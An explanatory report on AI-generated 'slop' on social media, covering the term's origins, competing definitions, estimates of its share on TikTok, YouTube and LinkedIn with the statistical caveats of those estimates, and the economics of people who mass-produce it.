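# AI slop on social media: how it spreads, who profits and what it does to online information

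## What is AI slop, and where did it come from?

AI slop is the common name for cheap images, videos and text that people make in bulk with generative AI and post online to win attention or money. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a typical example, a sixty-second cartoon about cats that had 186.5 million views at the time. A poor ginger cat works harder to save for a ring, but his red-haired partner leaves with a white cat who arrives in a luxury car and buys her dresses. The white cat has a badly drawn third leg, and the ginger cat has human fingers.

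Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video from a written instruction, called a prompt. Few people search for the results; most see them in a feed, the endless list of posts or videos that a platform such as TikTok, YouTube or Facebook chooses for each user. A recommendation algorithm orders the feed by predicting what that user will watch or react to. It bases its predictions on engagement, which includes views, watch time, likes, shares and comments, even disgusted ones. Several platforms also run creator payment programmes, which pay account holders according to views or advertising revenue. As of August 2026, TikTok's programme had a threshold of 100,000 views in the past thirty days, Li and Banks report. Someone with no followers and no drawing skill can therefore hope to earn money if the algorithm recommends one of their posts.

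### The word

The English noun "slop" meant dung or slime by about 1400. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) starts later, with "soft mud" in the 1700s, and traces the word through pig feed to rubbish in general. The internet slang comes from 4chan, an anonymous message board, where users applied it to films and other culture that they thought lazy and interchangeable. The journalist Max Read, in *What is "slop," exactly?*, traces the slang to "goyslop", an antisemitic joke word that 4chan users coined in 2016, and Language Log's *Ask LLOG* quotes a dictionary entry that calls this derivation possible. But Li and Banks searched archives of the board and found "slop" in a post from February 2010. If that date is right, the slang did not start with "goyslop", though "goyslop" may have spread it.

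"Slop" has been linked with AI since about 2022, when the image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public and forum users began complaining about AI-generated pictures. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* dates the first references to AI slop to that year or earlier. The term took longer to appear in print. The earliest example in *Word* (O'Toole, 2024), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, is a *Rolling Stone* article of 27 January 2024. On 6 May 2024, an X user called deepfates wrote that "slop" was becoming the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email.

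Two days later, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) took up the idea in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* and added a moral argument. Willison uses language models daily and did not object to AI content in itself, but he thought it rude to generate something mindlessly and thrust it on people who never asked for it. His example was an AI-written Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. Later that month, Willison (2024) suggested that naming the practice might help more people recognise it as bad behaviour, as the word "spam" had done for unwanted marketing.

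The Star's *First came spam. Now, with AI, we’ve got slop* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article from that June, left open whether "slop" would end up "in the slang dustbin". The linguist Adam Aleksic, whom the newspaper had consulted, recalled in *The linguistic observer effect* that a search for the AI sense then returned only a few thousand hits. Within eighteen months, Cambridge had added an AI sense, in June 2025, and Merriam-Webster and Australia's Macquarie had both made the term their word of the year. The American Dialect Society followed on 9 January 2026. Its members had considered "AI slop" a year earlier, but this time, according to Zimmer (2026), in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, they chose plain "slop" because people now took the AI for granted.

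Dictionaries define slop differently. Merriam-Webster defines it as low-quality content made with AI, usually in quantity. Macquarie Dictionary's *Word of the Year 2025* (2025) leaves out quantity and adds errors and the condition "not requested by the user", which is close to Willison's test. That condition works well for an email or a travel guide but badly for a feed, where the platform picks nearly everything and users have requested almost none of it, good or bad. Cambridge's definition includes "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence", which makes AI typical but optional. Usage has also become looser, which makes slop hard to count or regulate. Some people now call any AI-generated content slop, as Making Science Public (2026) observes, and others use the word for anything plentiful and worthless.

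### From content farms to Facebook's image pages

The business model behind AI slop is much older than generative AI. Content farms, websites that publish cheap articles in bulk to carry advertisements, already relied on search engines and social media for readers. In 2016, a group of teenagers in Macedonia became notorious for inventing American political news. They posted eye-catching stories on Facebook, whose algorithms promoted the posts, and earned advertising revenue when readers clicked through to their websites.

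In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) describe the Macedonians as forerunners of what they found in 2023 and 2024. They searched Facebook for captions that recurred word for word on seemingly unrelated Pages (the public profiles that businesses, bands and hobbyists use), followed connections from those Pages to others, and kept the Pages that had posted at least fifty AI-generated images. These 125 Pages had a median of 81,000 followers. Houses and cabins were the most common subject, appearing on 43 Pages, and children, wood carvings and Jesus were also popular. The Pages used captions meant to draw a response, such as "Made it with my own hands!" or a plea for "marks" for a first cake. They seem to have paired captions with pictures carelessly. An image of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by smaller crabs, also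 had the "own hands" caption and drew 209,000 reactions. An unlabelled picture of a kitchen, from a Page that had once been about cooking, got 40 million views and was among Facebook's twenty most viewed posts of the third quarter of 2023.

The owners hoped to profit in different ways. Those DiResta and Goldstein class as spammers used the first comment to link to a website full of ads and sometimes AI-written text. Scammers used the pictures to offer products that did not exist or to get personal details from commenters. Others only gathered followers, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Fifty of the Pages had changed their names, and some had been stolen. The Page of a touring band, Rock the Nation USA, had about 9,400 followers until someone took it over at the end of December 2023, renamed it "Life Nature" and began posting AI images. It gained more than 300,000 followers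 in a week, which suggests that many were fake accounts.

Several Pages that had mostly posted clickbait links before AI images became easy to generate switched to AI pictures and posted more often. The pictures also reached people who followed none of these Pages. Between the second quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023, the share of Facebook feed views that went to recommended posts from sources the user had no connection to rose from 8% to 24%. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that the algorithm favoured the images because they drew reactions, though the researchers could not observe how it worked. Many commenters thought the pictures were real and congratulated AI-generated children on their paintings, while others posted warnings.

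The study documents a practice but cannot measure how widespread it is. It identified AI images by faults such as a statue with three hands, so it missed operators who were careful to avoid such faults. Nearly all the captions were in English, and the study included no interviews with the owners.

Since then AI slop has spread to other media. Li and Banks note that Spotify removed 75 million "spammy" tracks. Video became the dominant form as generators improved. OpenAI's Sora 2, now defunct, filled feeds with realistic clips in the autumn of 2025, and Google built its Veo 3 model into YouTube Shorts, so users can now make videos on the same platform that recommends them.

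### Three attempts at a definition

Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that anyone will ever define slop sharply. They instead describe a family resemblance, a set of features that typical slop shares, though no single feature decides what counts. *Superficial competence* means that the item has a finish that would have taken real skill without AI, but little substance, craft or wish to communicate. *Asymmetric effort* means that the maker did far less work than the same result would otherwise have required, though they may still have tried one prompt after another to get the right absurd effect. *Mass producibility* means that the item suits an online system for making and distributing content on a large scale, even if it interests hardly anybody (a video of one's own uncle dancing, say). Slop varies in how practical, personal and surreal it is, so a memo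 that an employee generates to satisfy a manager can count, as can the crab Jesus.

None of the three properties refers to a viewer, though Kommers and colleagues, who argue that slop has social and aesthetic value, grant elsewhere that human judgement helps to make something slop. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how far such judgement can be defined for writing. They asked 19 people in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define slop, and reduced the answers to seven features under three headings. Usefulness covers density (how much content a text has for its length) and relevance; information covers factual errors and bias; and style covers repetitive structure, incoherence and an ill-judged tone.

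Three professional copy-editors then read news articles, some written by people and some by AI, and short AI-written answers to search queries. They first judged whether each text was slop and then marked the faulty passages. They largely agreed on where the faults were, with between 64% and 80% of highlighted passages overlapping for each pair of editors. But they hardly agreed on whether a text was slop. Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much more common than the other, but a measure that allows for this rose no higher than 0.21.

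Still, the more faults the editors marked in a text, the more likely they were to call it slop (a correlation of 0.63). Each of the seven features raised the odds, with irrelevance raising them most. Which faults mattered also depended on the purpose of the text. The editors objected to padding, digression and unsuitable tone in news, and to errors and bad structure in short answers. Software did poorly at the same task. GPT-5, a 2025 model, called 8% of the texts slop, while the editors had called about a third slop. Its choices matched theirs barely better than chance, though newer models may do better.

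Li and Banks studied ordinary users' views by collecting 516 Reddit posts and comments that contained the phrase "AI slop" and were written between January 2023 and October 2025. They sorted what people said into four themes, and a single post could count under several. Defects in the content came up 305 times. Posters complained of melted bodies and misspelt signs, cruelty (kittens in a blender, puppies on a railway line), illogical plots and false information. In 35 of these mentions, the complaint was simply that no human had made the content. Another 110 mentions concerned what Li and Banks call algorithmic overreach, in which users repeatedly click "not interested" but the videos keep coming. A further 103 concerned resistance, including naming culprits, boycotting and erasing a decade of viewing history. The remaining 80 were about entertainment, and 68 of those expressed enjoyment.

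From this, Li and Banks define slop as "audience-contested AI-generated content characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics". That is, it is AI content that has the kinds of faults just listed, divides its audience and stays in circulation because of the platforms' incentives. Their sample is skewed, though, because everyone in it already used a term of abuse. It left out people who happily watch the cats and have never heard the phrase, so enjoyment is probably more common than the 68 mentions suggest.

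Together, these studies support defining AI slop as content that people make with generative AI in bulk and with little effort, and that its viewers judge to be of low quality. The criteria of bulk and low effort come from Kommers and colleagues, and the viewers' judgement comes from the other two studies. Because the definition includes that judgement, nobody can tell from a file alone whether it is slop.

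### Hard cases

If a director spends months on a single film, generating and rejecting AI shots until each is right, the film is not slop, even if it is bad, because it took a lot of work and was not mass-produced. Some viewers will still call it slop. When someone posted an AI-generated picture with a kind message about transgender children, one Reddit user replied "Good message bad execution" and another wanted a human artist to redraw it. People may reasonably object to AI art because of how it was made, but if "slop" meant all AI work, we would need another word for the material that people mass-produce.

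A lazy video that a person films with a phone may well be slop in Cambridge's broad sense, and Shaib and colleagues stress that human writing can read as slop too. But such a video is not AI slop, and the distinction matters because even a lazy person has to film each one.

A deepfake is a realistic fake of a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. If a forger spent weeks making a convincing video of a finance minister announcing a bank closure, the video would not be slop, but it could do far more damage than any number of cartoon cats. Some of the confusion in public argument about AI content comes from treating harmfulness and sloppiness as the same thing.

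Popular AI clips such as the cat saga are hard to classify. They take little effort to make, and feeds hold endless variations on the same cats and the same betrayals, but viewers disagree about whether they are slop. The 186.5 million views show that people watched, but people watch out of disbelief or disgust as well as pleasure. Some viewers do enjoy such clips. One Reddit poster praised a clip of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI Slop", while others insisted that what they liked could not be slop at all. Under the definition above, the same clip can be slop to one viewer and harmless fun to another. This disagreement seems unavoidable, so anyone who reports how much slop there is should say who judged it.

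### Poor culture before AI

An obvious objection is that most culture has always been poor, and *The Slop Cycle* traces that history. After Gutenberg, British printers sold chapbooks and ballads for pennies. Some were drivel, but many entertained and educated people who had seldom had access to expensive books. In the early 1700s, the hack writers of Grub Street in London produced so many pamphlets and so much scandal that Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 made "grubstreet" a word for inferior work. Yet Johnson had earned his early living as a hack writer himself, and Defoe and Swift wrote for the same market. By 1908, some 8,000 American nickelodeons, cinemas that charged five cents, were showing films continuously. Critics have also misjudged what was rubbish. Kommers and colleagues note that in 1939 the essayist Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's paintings and the songs of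 Tin Pan Alley as kitsch, but Rockwell now has a museum and the songs are known as the Great American Songbook.

Low quality is not new, and its history should make anyone wary of declaring a whole medium worthless, but that history is a weaker guide to what happens when costs fall. A Grub Street hack had to write each pamphlet, and a printer had to set it and find buyers for it. Because of those expenses, nobody made things that too few people would pay for. Suppose that a platform pays one dollar per thousand views. A video that costs 200 dollars to make needs 200,000 views to break even. If AI brings the cost down to ten cents, a hundred views are enough, and the maker can post two thousand videos for the former price of one and wait for the algorithm to promote any of them. Kommers and colleagues see a benefit here, since material for tiny audiences becomes worth making. But the low cost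 also removes the maker's reason to care whether a particular video is any good. Viewers are left to do the sorting, which takes attention and makes them doubt what they are seeing.

### Spam, deepfakes, disinformation and brainrot

Spam is closely related to AI slop, but it is defined by how it reaches people. DiResta and Goldstein count a Page as spam if it posts low-effort material at high frequency and either baits users towards an outside website or has fake followers. A Page can meet this definition without AI, for example by posting stolen photographs. Much early AI slop on Facebook was also spam, and Willison half-seriously proposed "slom" as a word for AI-generated spam. But a slop video that sits openly on its maker's own account and earns money only from views uses neither bait nor fake followers.

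Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive people. A person who makes slop for money doesn't have to care whether anyone believes it. No one was meant to believe in the crab Jesus, for example. The categories overlap when a propagandist produces falsehoods cheaply and in bulk, and Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2026) lists "slopaganda" as a term for this. Deepfakes are slop only when someone makes them in bulk and with little care.

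Brainrot is nonsensical, low-quality video that people watch compulsively, whether a person or an AI made it. The term became popular around the same time as "slop", which lost to "brain rot" as Oxford's word of the year for 2024 (Willison, 2025). The cat saga is arguably both brainrot and AI slop, but a video of a teenager shouting gibberish is only brainrot, and a dull AI-written article about kitchen cabinets is only slop.

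## How much of what people see is AI slop?

Published figures for the share of AI videos on TikTok range from 0.5% to 59%. Both could be correct, because the 0.5% is a share of posts uploaded on a day in 2024 and the 59% is a share of what the platform recommended to a single new account in 2026. The numbers of videos generated, uploaded, recommended and watched differ because people don't upload everything they generate, platforms recommend some uploads far more than others, and users swipe away from much of what is recommended. News reports often quote a figure for one of these as if it described another.

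Suppose people upload 1,000 videos to a platform in an hour, and 50 of them, or 5%, are slop. The algorithm recommends each slop video to 300 users and every other video to 100. Slop then makes up 15,000 of 110,000 recommendations, or 14%. But if users watch slop videos for four seconds on average and other videos for twenty, slop takes up only 3% of their viewing time. Both figures are accurate, so a critic could cite the first and the platform the second.

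Most researchers count all content made with AI, because it is easier to establish whether something was made with AI than whether viewers think it is poor. Their figures therefore include careful work as well as slop.

### Videos generated

In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate the 2026 output of text-to-video services at between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos. They began with two services they could observe directly. Over 54 days between February and April, they recorded about 3.3 million videos on the public feed of OpenAI's Sora, shortly before it closed, which would be 22 million a year. They calculated a rate of 111 million a year for HeyGen, another video service, from readings of a running counter on its homepage.

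Those measurements cover only 133 million of the 6.2 billion videos. The rest comes from figures that six other companies have published about themselves, including 3.8 billion from xAI's Grok Imagine. xAI reported 1.245 billion clips in thirty days, or about 15 billion a year. Coignion and colleagues divided that by four because the service makes about four variations for each prompt. The low end of the range therefore depends heavily on xAI's announcement and on the decision to count those variations as one video.

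The estimate of 9.5 billion allows for growth at Grok Imagine and for services that publish no clear count. It includes about a billion videos from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, a figure inferred from its competitors because ByteDance had disclosed no usable data.

The middle estimate, 7.16 billion AI clips a year, is close to the number of videos people upload to YouTube annually, about 7.3 billion by the company's own figures. But the AI clips last 6.5 seconds on average, compared with 615 seconds for a random sample of YouTube uploads. A year of AI clips therefore contains about 1% as much footage as a year of YouTube uploads.

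Coignion and colleagues estimate these services' electricity use in 2026 at 724 gigawatt-hours, with a likely range of 477 to 1,161. That is about 100 watt-hours per video, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for ten hours. About a quarter of this goes into generating the videos, and the rest goes into training the models, idle machines and data-centre overheads. The researchers project that electricity use would rise 74-fold if people generate about thirteen times as many videos in 2030 and the clips get longer and sharper. If demand and quality stay as they are, more efficient hardware and software would cut electricity use by about two-fifths.

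Nobody knows how many of these clips reach a feed. The total includes advertisements, shots for films, jokes for one friend and failed attempts that their makers deleted. But it leaves out clips from services that edit existing footage or animate a talking presenter, and some of those do reach feeds.

### Videos uploaded

Uploads are easier to study, at least on TikTok, where each post has an identification number. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) worked out how TikTok builds these numbers, then requested every number that might exist for a given moment to see which ones led to a post. They collected nearly all the accessible posts from one hour of 10 April 2024, and from one minute of every hour over a full day. They estimated that people posted 269 million times that day. Of the posts still available, 0.5% had a tag for AI-generated content, which covers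 AI sound and filters as well as pictures.

This is the best sample of uploads in the literature, but the 0.5% is a minimum because Steel and colleagues found AI posts that had no tag. The sample is also old, dating from April 2024, before Sora 2 or Veo 3 existed.

TikTok's own, more recent count of labelled videos stood at 1.3 billion in November 2025, according to Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, and at more than 3 billion in July 2026, according to ChannelX (2026). These are running totals, so they don't show what share of videos is labelled, but the difference between them allows a rough estimate. An increase of 1.7 billion over about eight months is about seven million videos a day. If people were still posting 269 million times a day, that would be between 2% and 3% of uploads.

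That estimate could be wrong because TikTok may have labelled older videos during those months, and people may now post more than they did in 2024. The labels also come from creators' own declarations, TikTok's AI tools and its detection software (TikTok, 2026). If the software improves, the count rises even if the amount of AI content does not.

Many AI videos also have no label. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for each of 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Only about half of the TikTok videos with AI imagery were labelled. *Improving Detection and Understanding the Effects of AI-Generated Videos* (Ruffin, Patel and colleagues) identified 485 AI videos in TikTok searches about American politics around the start of 2025, and none were labelled. If half of AI uploads still go unlabelled, the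 true share would be nearer 5%.

AI may account for a larger share of still images. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of X around the 2024 American election, used detection software and classed about 12% of images and about 1% of texts as AI-generated. A tenth of the people who shared such images shared 80% of them. Because so few accounts post most of these images, the number a user sees will vary widely with whom they follow and what the algorithm picks for them.

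Even a perfect figure for slop's share of uploads would reveal little about what people see, because most uploads get very few views. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026), in *TubeStats and TokStats*, drew random samples of YouTube videos by trying possible video addresses. In one sample, a video with 150 views ranked above about two-thirds of all videos on the site. Slop's share of uploads would therefore overstate its share of views if most slop goes unwatched, or understate it if the algorithm favours slop.

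### Videos recommended

Many of the headlines about AI slop come from two tests by Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools. For its *AI Slop Report*, with data from October 2025, Kapwing staff opened a new YouTube account and went through the first 500 videos in its feed of Shorts (short vertical videos). They classed 104 of them, or 21%, as AI-generated. They repeated the test on TikTok in May 2026 and classed 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59%, as AI slop.

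Using a new account is sensible because an old account's feed mostly reflects its owner's habits. A new account gives some idea of what the platform recommends when it has almost no data on the user. But few people are new users, and someone who has spent a year watching football will see a different feed.

If the 500 videos were a random sample, the usual margin of error would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of videos. The margin would be 3.6 percentage points either way for YouTube and 4.3 for TikTok, giving ranges of about 17% to 24% and 55% to 63%. Those ranges would seem precise enough to prove that TikTok's feed was worse.

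But the formula assumes that each video is an independent draw, and videos in a feed are not. The algorithm chooses each one partly by the user's reactions to those before it, and the account's location and language affect all 500. Survey statisticians, who have the same problem when they interview many people from one village, multiply the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Here m is the number of videos per account, and ρ measures how much more alike two videos from one account are than two from different accounts. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike, to 1, when each account sees either only slop or none. Even if ρ were only 0.05, the factor for 500 videos would be about 5, and the TikTok margin would grow from 4 points to 22. Kapwing could not have calculated the real margin, because estimating ρ requires more than one account.

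The tester may also have changed the feed. Stopping to work out whether the cat in a video is real adds to that video's watch time, and a recommendation algorithm may then show more cat videos. Kapwing does not report how long its tester spent on each video.

Kapwing's figures are also uncertain because its labelling is inconsistent, and testing more accounts would not fix that. Kapwing defines slop as careless, low-quality content, but its TikTok test counted every video with obvious AI visuals, along with low-quality compilations that had clearly AI-written scripts and voiceovers. The test would therefore count a well-made AI animation as slop but miss a realistic AI clip that fooled the tester. The YouTube figure is also unclear, because Kapwing's YouTube report describes the 104 videos as AI-generated in one place and as slop in another, and its TikTok report calls the same videos "AI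 brainrot". A heading in the TikTok report also gives the share of slop as one in three videos, directly above the test that found 59%.

Kapwing also classed 165 of the YouTube videos, or 33%, as brainrot, which people can make without AI. The marketing site PPC Land misreported this in a headline saying that a third of the Shorts feed was AI-generated slop. The 21% and the 33% can't be added together, because Kapwing does not say how many videos were in both groups.

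Kapwing concluded that TikTok served nearly three times as much slop as YouTube. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of videos. But the tests were seven months apart, and video generators spread and improved in that time. Each platform was also tested with only one account. The difference may come from the platforms, the dates, the accounts or the way the testers applied their definition. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* also points out that Kapwing has a commercial interest in the subject. The counts may still be accurate, but a company that wants publicity has little reason to choose the more cautious of two ways to count.

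Kapwing's larger TikTok count gives a better idea of which subjects attract slop. Its staff classified 10,742 videos across 20 categories, taken from the pages that TikTok displays for popular hashtags. Children's videos had by far the highest share of slop. Science and education followed at 35.0%, then health at 33.8% and history at 33.5%, while fitness, music and fashion were all below 2%. This pattern makes sense because an AI-generated character can explain digestion cheaply, while a fashion account usually needs a real person to wear the clothes.

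The overall average of those 10,742 videos would mean little, because 2,000 of them came from the children's category. But the new account's 59% was higher than the share in any of the 20 categories. A feed that mixed the categories in any ordinary proportion would have contained much less slop. TikTok may recommend AI videos to new users especially often, or the tester's pauses may have led it to recommend more of them, but one account isn't enough to tell.

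For this reason, Stanusch and colleagues studied search results instead of feeds. About 25% of the top TikTok results for hashtags including #health, #history and #trump contained AI imagery. On Instagram, they found only 13 such posts among all the top results. Their health and history hashtags overlap with Kapwing's categories, and a rise from about a quarter in June 2025 to about a third in May 2026 is plausible, but the hashtags, countries and methods differ too much to call it a trend.

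Ruffin and colleagues found a lower share of AI videos in their searches, 14.7% of 3,293, even though three of their four search terms contained "AI". That share applies only to those searches. "Trump And Elon", the one term without "AI", returned a larger proportion of AI videos than two of the others.

### What a better audit would involve

Researchers have already measured how much political content people see on TikTok, and the same methods could be used for slop. For *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 automated test accounts with varied interests during the 2024 American election and collected more than 217,000 different videos. For *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues recruited 366 people to mark the videos in their own feeds that they considered political. The second method would suit slop especially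 well because it records the viewer's own judgement.

No comparable study of AI slop in video feeds seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but Rutgers University has one on text under way. Its *Social AI Feed Detector*, a browser extension, measures AI-generated content in the X and LinkedIn feeds of people who consent. The study has no published results yet.

A better test wouldn't have to be much bigger than Kapwing's. If ten new accounts each viewed 50 TikTok videos, researchers would still judge 500 videos, but the margin of error would fall from 22 points to about 8, again assuming ρ is 0.05. They could also see how much the ten feeds differed, which is probably more useful than knowing the average.

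### Videos watched

The best-known evidence on YouTube viewing comes from another part of Kapwing's 2025 project. Kapwing's staff looked up the 100 top trending channels in every country, noted which ones made AI slop, and took their view counts from Social Blade, a site that tracks channel statistics. According to Daily Dot, 278 of the 15,000 channels consisted entirely of AI slop, with more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers between them.

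Slop channels made up 1.9% of the channels. This share leaves out channels that mix slop with other videos, and it depends on which channels are counted. Kapwing cites a Guardian analysis in which nearly a tenth of the world's fastest-growing channels in July 2025 showed only AI content. The two figures do not conflict, because a new channel with sudden success will appear on a list of fast growers before it rivals established channels.

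The 63 billion views are a lifetime total, again without a denominator. Calculating prevalence would require the total views of all 15,000 channels, or of YouTube as a whole, over the same period. The figure does show that some slop draws many views. A South Korean channel called Three Minutes Wisdom, in which cute pets defeat wild animals, had 2.02 billion views from 140 videos, an average of about 14 million each. But a view count doesn't show whether people watched to the end, and some views may come from bots. Stanusch and colleagues mention signs of artificially inflated views on some of YouTube's largest AI channels. Platforms hold the watch-time data that would show how much people watched, but outsiders have only view counts.

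### Text on LinkedIn and elsewhere

The closest thing to data on real people's feeds covers written posts. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, launched a browser extension in April 2026 that checks posts as users scroll past them. It then analysed 1,002,627 posts from users who had agreed to share their results. These posts had appeared on someone's screen, so 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* argues that they are better evidence than counts of everything on the web, much of which nobody reads.

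Pangram's best-known result is that 41% of LinkedIn posts were fully AI-generated. This applies only to posts of more than 250 words. The share falls to 30% for posts of 50 to 250 words, and Pangram excluded anything shorter because its software needs more text to work with. The Decoder published the results for all five platforms:

| Platform | 50 to 250 words | More than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
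| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

AI text made up 13.8% of everything Pangram scanned, PPC Land reports. Reddit's figures are low largely because replies made up 72% of the items there, and 98% of those replies were human-written. Someone who reads only the opening posts on Reddit would therefore see a much higher share of AI text than someone who reads the replies.

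Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that these figures are probably a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector dislike AI posts and are likely to block those who write them. That is reasonable, but the figures could also be too high, because people whose feeds are already full of AI text have the most reason to install a detector. Another detection company, Originality.ai, classed 53.7% of long LinkedIn posts as likely AI, according to PPC Land. Its sample was 3,368 posts from 99 influential profiles, and people who post to build a reputation may well use AI more than others do.

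None of these figures measures slop. A manager who has a model turn careful notes into paragraphs may produce a useful post that Pangram classes as AI. Shaib and colleagues also point out that not all AI-generated text reads as slop. On LinkedIn, the share that readers would call AI slop is presumably lower than 41%.

### How detector errors distort the figures

A detector misses some AI posts and flags some human ones. Its true-positive rate is the share of AI posts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human posts it flags. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 posts are AI-written, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It will flag 90 of the AI posts and 45 of the 900 human ones, or 135 in total. A researcher who reports the raw result will overestimate the AI share as 13.5% instead of 10%.

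Anyone who knows both rates can work backwards:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Here, that is (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 0.085 ÷ 0.85, which gives 10%. The first subtraction removes the false alarms, and the division makes up for the posts the detector missed.

False alarms matter most when AI content is rare. If only 1% of posts were AI-written, a detector that missed a tenth of AI posts and wrongly flagged 5% of human posts would flag nearly 6% of all posts, and about five in six of those would be human-written. When AI content is common, missed posts and false alarms partly cancel out. Pangram claims a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, and CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) describes a University of Chicago test that found almost no errors on medium and long passages. If the software nevertheless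 missed a tenth of AI posts, LinkedIn's 41% would become 46%. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, the corrected figure would be 42%. Either way, a large share of long LinkedIn posts is AI-written. Reddit's 3% for short posts is much less certain, because if the software wrongly flagged just 2% of human posts, the true share would be about 1%.

The correction works only if the detector's error rates were measured on similar material. A detector that does well on news articles may do worse on LinkedIn, where many people wrote formulaically long before AI. The correction also assumes that every post is either human or AI, but many posts are drafted by a person and polished by a model.

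When a detector's false-positive rate is missing, old data can sometimes provide it. Pew Research Center (2026) ran a detector over English-language web pages and warns that such software can mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. Fortune (2026) reports that 10% of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship, against about 2% five years earlier. ChatGPT did not exist then, so most of that 2% were probably false alarms. If the false-positive rate is 2% and the detector catches 90% of AI pages, the corrected figure for 2026 is (0.10 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 9%. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, more than a third showed signs of AI. The overall share is much lower because so many pages on the web are older than that.

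People who label videos by hand make mistakes, as detectors do, and Kapwing did not measure how often its tester made them. If the tester recognised 80% of the AI videos on TikTok and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true share of AI videos would be 72%, not 59%. If the tester recognised 95% but wrongly flagged 20% of the others, the true share would be 52%. These error rates are hypothetical but not extreme, and the 20-point gap between the results is more than twice as wide as the range from sampling error.

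The correction can recover the share of videos made with AI but not the share that is slop, because what counts as slop depends on the viewer. Kapwing could have asked several people to sort the same 500 videos, which would have taken each of them a few hours, and reported how often they agreed.

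## Who makes it, how, and what do they earn?

Accounts that publish little except AI content posted over 80% of the AI imagery that Stanusch and colleagues found in their TikTok searches, but only about 15% of what they found on Instagram. The people who run such accounts seldom give their names. The closest study of them is an ethnography, based on long observation and interviews, of makers of viral AI videos in China. Jiaru Tang, Xiaoting Yu, Patrik Wikström and Kylie Pappalardo carried it out between 2023 and 2025.

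*Behind "AI slop"* (2026), a summary from the authors' research centre, the ADM+S Centre in Australia, reports that a typical maker could produce more than 50 videos a week. Some makers said they earned between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month (roughly US$1,800 to $4,600). If those makers also produced 50 videos a week, they earned about 12 to 32 Australian dollars per video.

### From a popular format to a payment

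Makers start with something that has already gone viral, such as the "pet dance motorcycle" video, in which an animal performs a motorbike dance. *'Side job, self-employed, high-paid'* (Tang and Wikström, 2024) reports that a TikTok search for the phrase brings up hundreds of these clips, all animated with the same AI template. Many had tens of millions of views.

A maker who wants to join in works out what the successful clips have in common and writes it into a prompt that leaves some details open, such as the animal, its clothes and the street. Changing those details produces as many versions as the maker wants. The maker posts a few, generates many more like the one that does best, and posts those from several accounts on different platforms. Versions that fail cost very little to make, so the maker abandons them. An account with enough views may qualify for a creator payment programme,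 and the maker can also sell something to the audience.

Tang and Wikström interviewed Xiaonan, a maker of AI content who had lost his job at an internet company. He ran six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each, and said he had earned over US$5,500 from TikTok in July 2024. He said he earned from a "productivity gap", because he could make far more content than people working without AI.

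Other makers run dozens of accounts, each for viewers in a different country, an arrangement known as an "account matrix". Some reuse footage instead of generating it. They take popular videos from Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, replace the sound with AI narration in Spanish, Indonesian or Swedish, and post them abroad. The dubbing is clumsy and the subtitles are full of errors, but many of these videos get hundreds of thousands of views.

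### The odds that make a clip worth making

A clip is worth making when the chance that it succeeds (p), multiplied by what a success pays (V), exceeds the cost of making it (c):

p × V > c

Dividing both sides by V gives the worst odds a maker can accept, c ÷ V. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful video pays $200 and any other video pays nothing. A video that costs $40 to film must succeed at least one time in five to break even, while an AI clip that costs $1 need only succeed one time in 200. If the real odds are one in 100, either video brings in $2 on average, so the filmed one loses $38 and the AI clip earns a $1 profit.

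Posting more clips makes income steadier, though each clip's odds stay the same. If each clip has a one in 100 chance of earning money, someone who posts ten a month has a 90% chance of earning nothing that month. For someone who posts 200, that chance falls to 13%, and the average profit is $200. Stanusch and colleagues compare the approach to opening a combination lock by trying every number.

About a dollar is a realistic cost for making one AI video. *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research group AI Forensics, followed 354 TikTok accounts that post mostly AI videos. It estimated that making 10,289 of their clips would have cost between $8,100 and $25,800 at the rates video generators charged in autumn 2025, or about 80 cents to $2.50 each.

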